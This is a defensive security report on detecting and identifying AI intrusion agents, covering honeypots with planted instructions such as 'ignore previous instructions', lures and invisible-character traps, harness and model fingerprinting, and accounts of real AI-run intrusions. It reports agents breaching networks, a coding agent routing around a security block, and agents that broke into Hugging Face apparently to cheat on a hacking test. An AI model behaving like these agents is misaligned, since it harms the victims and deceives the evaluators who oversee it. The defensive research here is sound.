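Reworr and Volkov first tested several wordings on hacking agents built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Messages that posed as an important note from the user worked better than "ignore previous instructions". They worked less well when they asked directly for the agent's instructions, so the decoy begins with a harmless command. The time limit came from the same trials, in which agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds to read and type. Most ordinary bots also replied in under 1.7 seconds, so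 the limit can only rule out people.

### Eight possible agents in eight million interactions

The researchers put the decoys on ten addresses in various countries and gave some of them names that suggested government or defense systems. They also had the decoys listed on Shodan and Censys, search engines that attackers use to find exposed machines. In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 possible AI agents.

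Some of the eight were doubtful. One visitor had a median response time of 1.7 seconds and followed the planted instruction, but revealed nothing about its own instructions. Another also complied, but often left more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person who happened to follow the instruction.

These are early figures, published in January 2025. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The latest count, from Mittelsteadt and colleagues, is over 21 million connection attempts by early 2026, with no change in the number of potential or confirmed agents.

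The dashboard also shows that the 14 detections came from only seven addresses, three of which produced ten of the detections. None of those ten passed the timing test, so they could be a few people who kept coming back rather than agents.

The lack of new detections after December is also hard to interpret. At the earlier rate, more than four million further attempts should have produced nearly four potential agents. Agents may have become rarer on these decoys, or newer ones may have ignored the text. The timing limit is also outdated because it came from GPT-4o agents, and many newer models spend time reasoning before they act. In the honeypot run described at the start, Kimi-K3's corrected request arrived 8.3 seconds after first contact, which would be classified as human under this test.

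The count is weak evidence about attacks elsewhere, because the decoys offered only public SSH, which mostly attracts indiscriminate attacks on easy targets. Like network telescopes, they would miss an agent sent to attack a particular company. The test is also designed to detect only agents that work on their own, so it misses a person who uses a chatbot to write commands.

### What a rate of one in a million does to a detector

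The Palisade figures give a rough base rate for public SSH traffic of about one agent interaction per million. Suppose a defender has a detector that catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. In a million interactions, it produces:

true alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false alarms = 999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

That is about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. For any base rate, the share of alarms that are correct is:

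base rate × detection rate / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

Agents are probably more common now. Even the latest Palisade count predates the password attack of October 2026 that used the ARTEX agent framework. Nobody seems to have measured the current rate on SSH decoys, so the higher rates below are assumptions:

| Agents among all interactions | True alarms per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are correct |
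|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |

Agents would have to become a thousand times as common before half of this detector's alarms were correct. At the lowest rate, catching every agent would only raise the number of true alarms from 0.99 to 1. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would remove about 900 of the 1,000 false alarms.

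Planted instructions are useful because they have a far lower false positive rate than the detector in the table. Even if all eight of Palisade's first detections were false positives, the test mistakenly flagged only about one interaction in a million. The detector in the table would have raised about 8,100 false alarms on the same traffic. The number of agents the Palisade test missed is unknown.

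The ratio of true to false alarms is much higher for a decoy that gets almost no harmless visits. Suppose a company hides a fake server inside its own network. In a year, an inventory program that someone forgot to configure contacts it nine times, and an intruder contacts it once. An intruder detector with the same error rates would produce about 110 true alarms for each false one. The company doesn't even need the detector, because raising an alarm for every contact would produce only nine false ones a year.

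The Palisade decoys also had few harmless visitors, but Palisade was looking specifically for AI agents and had to pick them out from millions of hostile scripts.

### Why anomaly detection disappointed

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied base-rate reasoning to intrusion detection. The paper's opening example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Intrusions are also rare among the events a computer records, so Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits how well a detection system can perform.

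This was bad news for anomaly detection, in which a system learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. The approach appealed to researchers because it promised to catch attacks that nobody had seen before. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, examined why machine learning had trouble delivering on that promise:

- **Outliers.** Machine learning is best at recognising things similar to its training examples, but here it has to recognise things it has no examples of.
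- **The cost of errors.** A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be very expensive.
- **The semantic gap.** The system reports that something is unusual, but the defender needs to know what it means.
- **Variety.** Ordinary network traffic changes so much that unusual events happen all the time without any attack.
- **Evaluation.** Realistic data is hard to get, and attackers change their behavior in response to the detector.

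False alarms are still a burden, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite research on security teams in which up to 99% of alarms were false. The semantic gap between detecting unusual activity and knowing what it means is particularly wide for agents. If a server suddenly receives commands at a new pace, the cause could be an AI intrusion agent, a new maintenance script or an employee's coding assistant. A planted instruction narrows the gap because the defender knows in advance what a response to it would mean.

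### Why planted instructions are losing their effect

Attackers use the same trick, called prompt injection, on harmless agents. They put text in front of a model so that it follows someone other than its user. Zychlinski's page, for example, got coding agents to hand over secrets. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to train models to treat text in files and web pages as information, not orders. Pasquini and colleagues note that models and harnesses increasingly resist such instructions. If an attacker uses the same model as a customer's shopping assistant, any training that protects the assistant also weakens the defender's test.

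*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested various false statements and lures on attacking agents that used models from 2024, with and without phrases like "ignore previous instructions". The phrases helped in a few cases, such as convincing an agent that a machine had no weaknesses. More often they lowered the success rate, in many cases because the model or its provider recognised the manipulation. The paper concludes that prompt injection "may not be a reliable long-term strategy".

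Obeying a planted instruction is still good evidence that a visitor is a language model. But a visitor that ignores the instruction could be a script, a person or a well-trained model, and as training improves, a count like Palisade's will miss more agents.

Other tests check whether a visitor is reading the text without requiring it to obey instructions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest giving the visitor more text than a person could read in the available time, or watching how it adapts after a failed command. Long pauses at important decisions might mean that a person is reviewing the agent's work. Few of these ideas have been tested against an advanced agent that tries to hide. The next section covers the traps that Pasquini and colleagues built to recognise particular models and harnesses.

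### Lures that exploit how models read and search

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe 15 techniques for hiding real systems from agents, detecting agents and getting them stuck. Only one needs prompt injection, and the rest rely mainly on an agent's tendency to believe and pursue whatever looks useful.

Some of the lures would be too obvious to fool a skilled person. One is an email with a link to the company's directory server, whose address contains the words "no_hackers/thisIsATrap". Another is a script whose name suggests it turns off security software, but it raises an alarm when someone runs it. In another test, an agent explored a file server with many ordinary folders and one called "private_docs", which contained 250 more folders, each inside the last. In 20 trials, the agent consistently followed them to the bottom. A defender monitoring such a folder would see an agent go far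 deeper than most people would.

The most specific technique uses invisible characters that a model receives as text but a person can't see. For example, a file might contain the address site.com/page_for, followed by invisible characters that stand for "_llm". A person would type the short address, while a model may request the longer one. The web server's log shows which address the visitor used.

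The researchers tested a similar trick on a password. They inserted one of 11 special characters at random positions, between 1 and 20 times, then compared what a person copied from a text editor with what four models produced. For some characters, the output of all four models reliably differed from the person's copy. The method works only if the model writes out the password itself. An agent that passes the file straight to another program would submit the same characters as a script, and a harness could remove unusual characters before the text reached the model.

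To measure the other techniques, the researchers planted 249 false messages in 17 kinds of places, including command histories, web pages and file names, and tested them on three hacking agents with four models each. On average, between 55% and 68% of the messages worked, depending on the model. For many of the techniques, a message counted as working if another language model judged that the false information had ended up in the agent's notes.

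The paper also describes a full test on 11 vulnerable practice machines. PentestGPT with GPT-4o attacked each machine three times without the defense and three times with ten planted messages. It completed the initial break-in in 14 of 33 runs without the defense and in none with it. The paper reports this as 100% protection, but on four of the machines the agent never completed the initial break-in even without the defense. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the other seven, and from one model that is now old.

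### What happens when the agent expects traps

An attacker who knows about the traps can warn the agent. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried this in several ways, using data that was half clean and half trapped:

| Attacker's precaution | Traps that still worked | Clean items the agent wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | not measured |
| Showing it similar traps | 74% | 8% |
| Instructions that describe the traps | 1% | 94% |
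| Extra training on examples | 11% | 49% |
| Majority vote of several methods | 14% | 25% |

The agent now has a false alarm problem of its own. Suppose it finds 1,000 files and messages, ten of which are traps. With the majority vote, it would recognise about eight traps but also throw away about 248 of the 990 real items, including perhaps the password it needs. And if each trap works 14.19% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten works is:

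1 − (1 − 0.1419)¹⁰ = 78%

A defender who only wants an alarm needs just one decoy to work. Newer models may judge better than GPT-4o and make fewer errors of both kinds. But the attacker still has to trade the risk of missing a decoy against the risk of mistaking a real file for one, and real companies have many strange files that nobody planted.

### Comparing 21 models with 47 people

*Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) suggests that newer models also take bait. It summarises tests that the security company Horizon3 ran on 21 models from ten providers. Horizon3 gave each model 174 snapshots of the kind of information an attacker collects early on, such as file listings and web server responses, and asked it to mark the lines it would attack and the lines that looked like traps. An earlier study had given the same task to 47 human security testers.

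| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Took the bait, overall | 78.5% | 37% |
| Bait in file systems | 82% | 42% |
| Bait in web server settings files | 87% | 54% |
| Bait in web responses | 84% | 36% |
| Bait in web requests | 70% | 30% |
| Found the real weaknesses | 77.6% | 44% |

Every model attacked the traps more often than the human average, with rates from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recognising a trap made little difference. When a model wrote in its reasoning that something looked like a trap, it still attacked 73% of the time and avoided it 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that about 98% of traps looked suspicious and attacked 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick wrote this about roughly 10% and attacked 68%.

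Horizon3 sells security products, including an automated testing platform called NodeZero, which it promotes on the same page as the study. It benefits if companies worry about AI attackers and buy tools to deal with them, so the test's design deserves a close look. That design probably exaggerates the difference between models and people.

The models marked traps and real weaknesses at about the same rate, which would also happen if they marked almost everything of interest. They faced no penalty for marking a line, whereas a real attacker risks discovery with each attempt, and an operator can tell an agent to be selective. hrbrmstrMD points out that each model got one fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The test therefore measures which lines a model marks as targets, and an agent in a harness might behave differently.

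Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 120 professional testers explored a network containing honeypots. All 120 interacted extensively with the honeypots, even when the researchers had warned them. The human figure of 37% therefore doesn't mean that most people would get through a network without touching a decoy.

Bait made people 22% less likely to target the real weaknesses nearby, but had no statistically significant effect on the models, which marked both. This seems to contradict the result for the agent that went down 250 folders, but the difference may come from the tasks. A model that marks lines on one page can choose everything at once, whereas an agent that runs one command at a time has to use steps on the decoy. A company should therefore not count on bait to protect the real server next to it.

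It is also unclear how warnings about decoys affect AI attackers. According to hrbrmstrMD, the security company Tracebit found that telling AI attackers about possible decoys sharply reduced their success, even for Claude Opus 4.7. In the Horizon3 test, suspicion hardly changed which targets the models attacked. Both results could be true if a warned agent still touches decoys but also wastes effort or avoids real targets, as the warned agents in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* did. Nobody has run the two tests under the same conditions.

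### Decoys that work on any intruder

The simplest replacement for planted instructions is a decoy that works the same way no matter who touches it, such as a fake server, a fake document or the canary credentials described earlier. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't help it avoid a fake key, since, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out, an intruder can't test a key without using it.

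Such decoys only catch intruders who come across them. Agents can also sometimes recognise decoys and avoid them, especially when their operators tell them what to look for. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that honeypots cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to millions. Language models may lower that cost. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a short program that uses a model to imitate a Linux machine, and made it imitate a smart fridge instead by rewriting the prompt. The demonstration includes no measurements of how long an attacker would be fooled.

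A defender who also wants to know whether the intruder is an agent can combine the two kinds of test. The defender places an ordinary decoy inside the network, where few scripts from the public internet can reach it, and gives a reading test, such as a password with invisible characters, only to visitors who touch the decoy. If one in five of those visitors were an agent, the detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would be right in 99.6% of its alarms. On Palisade's public traffic, the same detector would be right in about one in a thousand alarms.

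## Identifying the model and the harness behind an attack

A password with invisible characters can reveal that an intruder is a language model, but it can't identify the model or the harness that runs its commands. Of the two, the harness is more like the software that older fingerprints detected, because it is an ordinary program whose default settings stay the same while the agent switches from curl to Nmap to a Python script.

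### Defaults that come from the harness

On websites, Kang and colleagues could tell apart three agents that all used the same model, so the differences had to come from the harness. Intrusion agents mostly work outside the browser, where the traces come from how the harness runs commands. Pasquini and colleagues read the source code of about twenty harnesses and looked for differences that a target could notice. These are the main ones:

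| Trait | What differs between harnesses | What the target sees |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | When the harness stops a slow command, or leaves it running and lets the model continue | When a delayed request closes, or when the next one arrives |
| Parallel commands | Whether several commands run together or one by one | Requests that overlap, or that wait for each other |
| Secret masking | Which passwords and keys the harness hides from the model | A stolen key that comes back whole, shortened or not at all |
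| Output length | Where the harness cuts long output | Which of several planted markers the agent uses |
| Memory | When the harness removes old output from the model's context | The agent fetching a page it already had |
| Web client | Headers, retries, and whether http addresses become https | The same details in each request |
| MCP client | The client's name, its listed abilities and the order of its messages | The opening messages of a session |

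Some harnesses mask part of a secret before passing it to the model, which leaves an especially clear trace. If a server shows an agent the key abcdef12345678wxyz, the open-source harness Hermes Agent may pass only abcdef...wxyz to the model. The model may then try to log in with the shortened key, including the dots. OpenClaw also masks some secrets, but it uses the single character "…" instead of three dots, so the punctuation can distinguish the two harnesses.

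The last two rows of the table help only when the agent uses the harness's own clients. In the Kimi-K3 run, every request came from curl, so the headers gave no sign of OpenClaw. Clients also send a name when they connect over MCP, the protocol that lets agents call outside services. The harness fills in that name when it makes the connection, but a model that writes the message itself and sends it with curl makes one up. Kimi-K3 used "netherby-recon", while Mistral-Medium-3.5, also running in OpenClaw, used "openclaw-agent", which revealed its harness.

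### Timing a request that gets no answer

Pasquini and colleagues measured harnesses' time limits with a decoy that posed as a control system for a fleet of computers whose last software update had failed. When an agent asks the decoy to retry the update, the decoy sends nothing for 150 seconds. The agent has no reason to expect a delay, so it normally leaves the harness's default limit in place. Three possible harnesses would then behave as follows:

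| Harness's rule | What happens to the delayed request | When the agent's next request arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Stop commands after 30 seconds | The caller closes it at 30 seconds | After 30 seconds |
| Let the model continue after 60 seconds | It stays open, and the decoy answers at 150 seconds | Soon after 60 seconds |
| Wait up to 300 seconds | It stays open, and the decoy answers at 150 seconds | After 150 seconds |

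Among the harnesses the researchers examined, the first pattern points to one and the second to another. The third shows only that the limit is longer than 150 seconds.

Some harnesses stop a command after a set time without output, while others stop it after a set total running time. The delayed request can't distinguish a 60-second silence limit from a 60-second total limit, because the command prints nothing while it waits. So the decoy also serves a log that sends a new line every 45 seconds. Each line resets the silence timer, so a harness with a silence limit keeps reading, while one with a total limit closes the connection at 60 seconds.

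The model can make the measurement unreliable by setting its own time limit or running the command in the background. According to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026), Microsoft saw an agent do something similar during a real intrusion at an internet provider. The agent was using CyberStrikeAI, a security-testing framework, to probe Oracle database services. After a failed attempt, it raised its timeout from six seconds to eight, so a defender would have been wrong to treat either number as a fixed default.

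### Recognising four harnesses

The same decoy leaks three credentials in its log, any of which lets the agent continue. One is a password inside a web address, and the other two are signed tokens, strings that prove permission to use a service. The four harnesses in the test show them to the model differently:

| Credential | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
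| Password in a web address | Whole | Masked | Whole | Whole |
| Two-part token | Masked | Whole | Whole | Whole |
| Three-part token | Masked | Masked | Whole | Whole |

Each observation leaves a set of possible harnesses, and the defender keeps only those that appear in every set. If an agent uses the whole password and later the whole two-part token, the sets are:

whole password: {Hermes Agent, OpenCode, Claude Code}

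whole two-part token: {OpenClaw, OpenCode, Claude Code}

both: {OpenCode, Claude Code}

The defender then needs the timing tests to choose between the last two. The decoy also includes an instruction for agents to check each failed computer before a retry, and it takes a second or two to answer each check. If the model requests four checks in one step, they overlap when the harness runs them in parallel and run one after another when it doesn't.

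The method identified the right harness in 92% of runs, with accuracy ranging from 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw to 96% for Claude Code. These percentages are consistent with six errors in 72 runs. The researchers wrote the rules from the harnesses' source code before the runs, so the rules weren't fitted to the results.

They also separated conclusive evidence from evidence that the model could have produced itself, for example by sending output through another program before the harness could mask it. Conclusive evidence decided 44% of the runs and was always right. Weaker evidence correctly decided another 47%. Of the six errors, three came from misleading weak evidence and three from sessions of four to six requests, which were too short to give any evidence.

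Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so some of the behavior that identified it may have come from the model rather than the harness. The agents also attacked from the researchers' own lab. A real attacker may connect through a proxy that closes idle connections after its own time limit, and the defender would then be measuring the proxy's limit.

### Making the agent state its model

The model is harder to identify from technical traits, because it only produces text. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoys that give up a prize only after the agent states its model or writes something. They call them shibboleth traps, after a biblical story in which the way people pronounced that word revealed where they came from. The Kimi-K3 run took place on an early version of one of these traps, which works like this:

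1. The agent finds an MCP server that appears to hold keys for electrical substations.
2. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server ask the client's model to write something. The decoy makes this feature mandatory and requires the agent to name the model that will do the writing.
3. The decoy refuses placeholders, badly formatted names and names that agents commonly borrow from other models. It never gives an example of a valid name, because agents would copy it.
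4. Once it accepts a name, the decoy asks for an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The agent can't send the same text twice.
5. After the last accepted text, the decoy hands over fake keys and database credentials.

The refusals in step 3 matter because agents often give the name of a model that is no longer available. Across three traps, 13 of the 15 models tested claimed at some point to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 12 claimed to be GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 5 gave six false names before its real one. The first name an agent sent was correct in 76% of runs, while the first name that wasn't on a list of known false ones was correct in 89%.

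Asking for the agent's model name through a required protocol field worked much better than planting a message that asked for it. The field got the real name in 14 of 15 runs, and the message got it in none of 30. The planted message also exposed the decoy. The researchers could assess suspicion in 21 of those 30 runs. The agent recognised the message as an attempt to manipulate it in all 21, and in 12 it called the server a honeypot or trap because of the message.

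### How much one answer can reveal

Some questions separate agents better than others. Almost every agent loads a website's front page in the same way, while a registration form gives each one room to differ. Pasquini and colleagues call each point where the agent must supply something a gate, and define the discriminative power of a gate g as:

δ(g) = average of TV(P, Q) over all pairs of different agent configurations

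A configuration is a model in a particular harness, and P and Q are the probabilities of each possible answer for the two configurations in a pair. TV is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all answers x

Suppose a login page receives the username "admin" from one configuration 80% of the time and "root" the other 20%. A second configuration sends "admin" 60% of the time and "root" 40%. Then:

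TV = ½ × (|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4|) = 0.2

If both configurations are equally common and the distance between them is 0.2, a defender who sees one login and picks the likelier source will be right (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 60% of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. At a distance of 1, the two configurations never produce the same login, so one login is enough to tell them apart.

When asked for a paragraph of text, two models rarely write the same one, but neither does one model asked twice. The defender therefore can't identify the model by looking up its answer in a table of past answers, and has to compare writing styles.

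Calculating δ exactly would require knowing how likely every possible answer is, so the researchers estimated it by experiment. Claude Opus 5 designed the traps. In each round, five models that were hard to tell apart attacked a trap three times each, and another AI agent tried to sort the anonymous records by model. The system then asked the attacking agents whether they had suspected a decoy, and a further agent revised the trap. This process can also produce new traps when attackers learn to recognise the old ones.

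### Recognising a model by its writing

The text classifier breaks each word into every run of two to five characters, so "key" becomes "ke", "ey" and "key". It counts these pieces and gives more weight to rare ones, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The average of these lists over all texts from one attack is that attack's fingerprint, f. Each known model m has a template, T, which is the average fingerprint from a few attacks that the researchers ran with it.

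The classifier subtracts the overall average, μ, from the fingerprint and from every template. It then picks the model with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

chosen model = the m with the highest cos(f − μ, T − μ)

An invented example with two models and two character pieces shows why the subtraction helps. Model A's template is (0.5, 0.2) and model B's is (0.2, 0.5), so the average template is (0.35, 0.35). The new attack's fingerprint is (0.40, 0.25).

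| | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|
| Before subtracting the average | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| After subtracting it | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Both models write in English about the same substations, so their texts share most of their character pieces. Subtracting the average removes this overlap and leaves the differences.

A defender can add a new model by running a few attacks with it and saving the result, without retraining anything. More complicated methods did no better on the models they had learned from and did worse on new ones.

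### Results for 15 models

The main test covered 15 models, three harnesses and seven kinds of task, such as stealing data or getting in quietly. Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code. The researchers repeated the writing test with one task or one harness left out of the classifier's examples, to see whether the classifier still worked under unfamiliar conditions. The second trap used A2A, a protocol for messaging between agents.

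| Evidence | MCP trap | A2A trap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated name alone | 88% | 90% |
| Writing alone, familiar task and harness | 45% | 54% |
| Writing alone, unfamiliar task | 36% | 54% |
| Writing alone, unfamiliar harness | 41% | 51% |
| Name and writing combined | 90–91% | 92% |

Guessing at random would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing does help identify the model. But when the classifier used only the writing, it named the wrong model in roughly half of the runs or more. Accuracy also varied by model, and with familiar tasks and harnesses, the classifier recognised 81% of Grok-4.6's runs but only 21% of GLM-5.3's.

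The combined figure of 90% to 92% therefore depends mostly on agents giving their real names. Adding the writing raised it by only two or three percentage points.

In a separate test of six models on the A2A trap, instructing the models to give a false name cut the accuracy of their stated names from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identifying models from their writing fell only from 81% to 77%.

Those writing figures are higher than the ones in the table probably because the test used fewer models and a single task that the classifier already knew. The false names belonged to models outside the set of 15, so the defender could simply ignore any stated name for which it had no writing samples. This rule raised combined accuracy under concealment from 8% to 79%. An attacker could defeat it by choosing the name of a common model, such as one from DeepSeek. The instruction also didn't tell agents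 to change their writing style or have a different model write the texts, which would be a harder test.

Stated names have one clear advantage over writing, since they can reveal a model the defender has never seen. In a small deployment, the traps recorded real attack attempts, and one agent identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which was in the researchers' tests.

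Using a decoy to identify the model and harness works only if the agent finds the decoy, believes it is real and completes the steps it asks for. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which Rouxii, an AI hacking agent, correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt described what to look for, and 19% when it didn't.

### Identifying a model family from shell commands

If an intruder gets a command session on a decoy, the defender can study its commands without asking it to write anything. *Trace* (2026), by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, does this. According to Pasquini and colleagues, *Trace* identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions, with seven models to choose from.

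That is far higher than the 36% to 54% from writing, but the test was much easier. Every agent had the same task against the same target, in one scenario modelled on a hacking competition. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning how each model solves that particular puzzle. The browser classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues built had the same weakness on unfamiliar websites.

The list of candidates was also closed, so the classifier must give one of its seven answers even when the attacker uses an eighth model. If a third of real attackers used unlisted models, the best possible result would be:

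0.98 × 2/3 = 65%

The test included only one model from each family, so the result doesn't show that two versions of DeepSeek, for example, would look alike to the classifier. *Trace* doesn't try to identify the harness.

The similarly named *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports 96% accuracy in distinguishing among six older models. The tester instructs the agent to copy awkward strings into a tool and watches how it repairs the resulting errors. This method is useful for checking whether a company really sells access to the model it advertises, but a defender under attack can't expect the intruder's agent to follow instructions.

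### Traits of attack frameworks in use

Recent attacks have involved harnesses that the four-harness test didn't cover, including ARTEX, which attackers used in the October password spray. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), ARTEX doesn't include a model of its own. Operators can connect it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and others, and the operators whose installations investigators examined mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models. An investigator who recognises ARTEX can therefore reasonably guess that the model is DeepSeek, but can't be sure from that alone.

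*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that agents using ARTEX and similar frameworks label their own work in User-Agent headers such as "pentest-recon", in the names of resources they create in a victim's cloud, and in task numbers of the form "pentest-i" followed by six digits. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* also lists leaked task numbers, along with strings of "zz" and more than 270 commands in an hour.

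Some of these traits are more specific than others. A script could easily match a rate of 270 commands an hour, or one every 13 seconds, and a hurried person might approach it. The word "pentest" is weak evidence of a particular framework, since models in general-purpose harnesses pick similar names, such as Kimi-K3's "netherby-recon" in OpenClaw. The task number is more specific because it appears to come from a counter in the framework.

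A counter can also link attacks. Suppose one company finds the number 000412 in its logs, a second finds 000431 an hour later, and the first then finds 000440. The numbers are consistent with a single installation attacking both. McCarthy and Ramati used this kind of pattern, along with overlapping proxy addresses and an unusual build of boto3, Amazon's Python library for its cloud services, to connect activity at more than a dozen organisations. They were more confident in some of those links than in others. An investigator can learn more about the operator from such a match than from the name of the software, as with the shared multiplier that tied three ZMap machines to one job.

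The name alone is weak evidence of who the operator is. ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub on October 8, 2026, but hundreds of modified copies exist, and McCarthy and Ramati warn that unrelated attackers use them. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 exposed control consoles, counted by IP address, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal.

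The consoles are visible because ARTEX exposes them to the internet by default, and many operators never change this setting either. A defender could check whether an attacking address also hosts a console. This would rarely have helped in the linked campaign, where nearly every request came through a different proxy and requests to one target came from more than 220 addresses. The proxies would also make timing tests difficult, because the defender would first have to work out which requests came from the same agent.

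Frameworks that run several agents at once also make overlapping requests harder to interpret. The requests could come from separate agents, even if the harness runs each agent's commands one by one. In the intrusion at the internet provider, data collection and the spread to other servers went on in parallel.

Wiz, where McCarthy and Ramati work, and Huntress both sell security products, so they benefit if readers believe that agent attacks are common and that the right product can catch them. Their reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed, and an operator who removed the labels would be less likely to be noticed, so the reports don't show what share of agents label their work. The FBI also describes ARTEX traffic as noisy, though its notice draws partly on outside research.

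McCarthy and Ramati report that several of Wiz's existing rules caught the linked campaign without checking for an agent framework. Investigators then used the labels to help work out what was behind it.

### How long these traits may last

As with ZMap's 54321, developers chose harness defaults for practical reasons and can change them in any update. The 92% result applies to particular versions, such as OpenClaw 2026.10.3. An attacker can also edit an open-source harness, and an agent could make the edit itself. Setting one harness's time limit to another's default would both hide the first harness and point the defender to the wrong one.

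Removing every trait takes more work than deleting one constant, because the attacker must handle time limits, masking, output length and parallel commands separately. The attacker also gets little feedback, since a decoy that waits 150 seconds looks like a slow server and nothing in its answer shows that the delay was a test.

An operator can't remove a model's writing habits by changing a harness setting, but they can switch models. Unit 42 found that the attacker who ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent had also set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. In such a case, the harness may be the better clue for linking attacks over time. To use writing habits, the defender needs new samples for each model.

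Harmless agents also have these traits. All four harnesses in the test have ordinary users, and Claude Code is a common programming tool. Sophos, another security vendor, recorded a coding agent that tried to use certutil, a Windows program that attackers often misuse for downloads, to download Python from the official website. When a security rule blocked it, the agent tried several variations and then switched to a second program that attackers also misuse. The agent was a developer's assistant, so a defender who saw that sequence and correctly identified the harness would not have found an attacker.

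## What earlier techniques would have caught in documented AI intrusions

Investigators have published several accounts of AI intrusion agents outside the laboratory, but most of those investigators could see more than a victim normally can. Four cases have enough public detail to compare with the older detection techniques: a campaign that Anthropic found in 2025, the break-in at Hugging Face, attacks that Unit 42 investigated, and a visitor that Amazon recorded on a decoy. In each case, some techniques could have raised an alarm, though nobody reported one, and others lacked the evidence they need.

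### GTG-1002, known only from the model's side

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next phase.

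Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude, but its report includes no records from the targets' networks and doesn't mention whether any target had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic contacted it. There is therefore no public evidence that any older technique raised an alert, and we can only infer from Claude's activity which ones could have.

The attackers relied mostly on open-source tools. These included network scanners, which may have left marks in their packets, but the report doesn't name the scanners. The attackers also used password crackers and programs for analysing software. These usually run on the attacker's own machine, on files the attacker already has, so the target receives no traffic from them.

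Claude's mapping of internal networks would have been easier to detect. It mapped several address ranges in one successful intrusion and catalogued hundreds of services elsewhere. Scanning whole ranges usually causes the failed connections that the threshold random walk counts, but only a sensor that could see internal traffic would have recorded them.

Claude also tested stolen credentials on internal APIs, databases, container registries (stores of packaged software) and logging systems, to learn which credential worked where. Suppose it tried four credentials on 25 services each, and every credential worked on two:

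attempts = 4 × 25 = 100

failures per credential = 25 − 2 = 23

average failures per service = (100 − 8) / 25 = 3.7

In this invented example, a defender who counts failed logins per credential across all services would see 23, but one who checks each service separately would see only about four. A victim would therefore have needed to combine the login records of all its services. If one of the four credentials had been a canary, a single logged attempt to use it would have been enough to reveal the intrusion.

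Anthropic reports thousands of requests at peak times, at several operations per second, and considers this proof that the model was working autonomously. But individual targets may have received requests more slowly. Three operations per second, spread evenly over 30 targets, would give each target one every ten seconds. Some operations, such as sorting stolen data, may have sent nothing to a target. The traffic was probably spread less evenly, so some targets may have received fast bursts, but the report doesn't give the rate for any of them.

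The behavior common to the campaign's intrusions was also hard for any one victim to detect, because each organisation normally sees only its own part of a campaign. Claude worked on several targets at once and kept a separate context for each. A method like BotMiner might have found similarities between the intrusions if the victims had pooled their records.

### How Hugging Face noticed its intruder

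The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better documented, and Hugging Face itself explained how it noticed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous agent system, but the company could not name the model. The models were OpenAI's, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability. HiddenLayer, a security company, writes that Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on that test. OpenAI's technical report attributes it mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. breached.company lists two further investigations, one by JFrog, whose software the agents had misused, and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. It finds that all four accounts agree on the forensic evidence. The accounts also correct early news stories that described a single agent working over one weekend.

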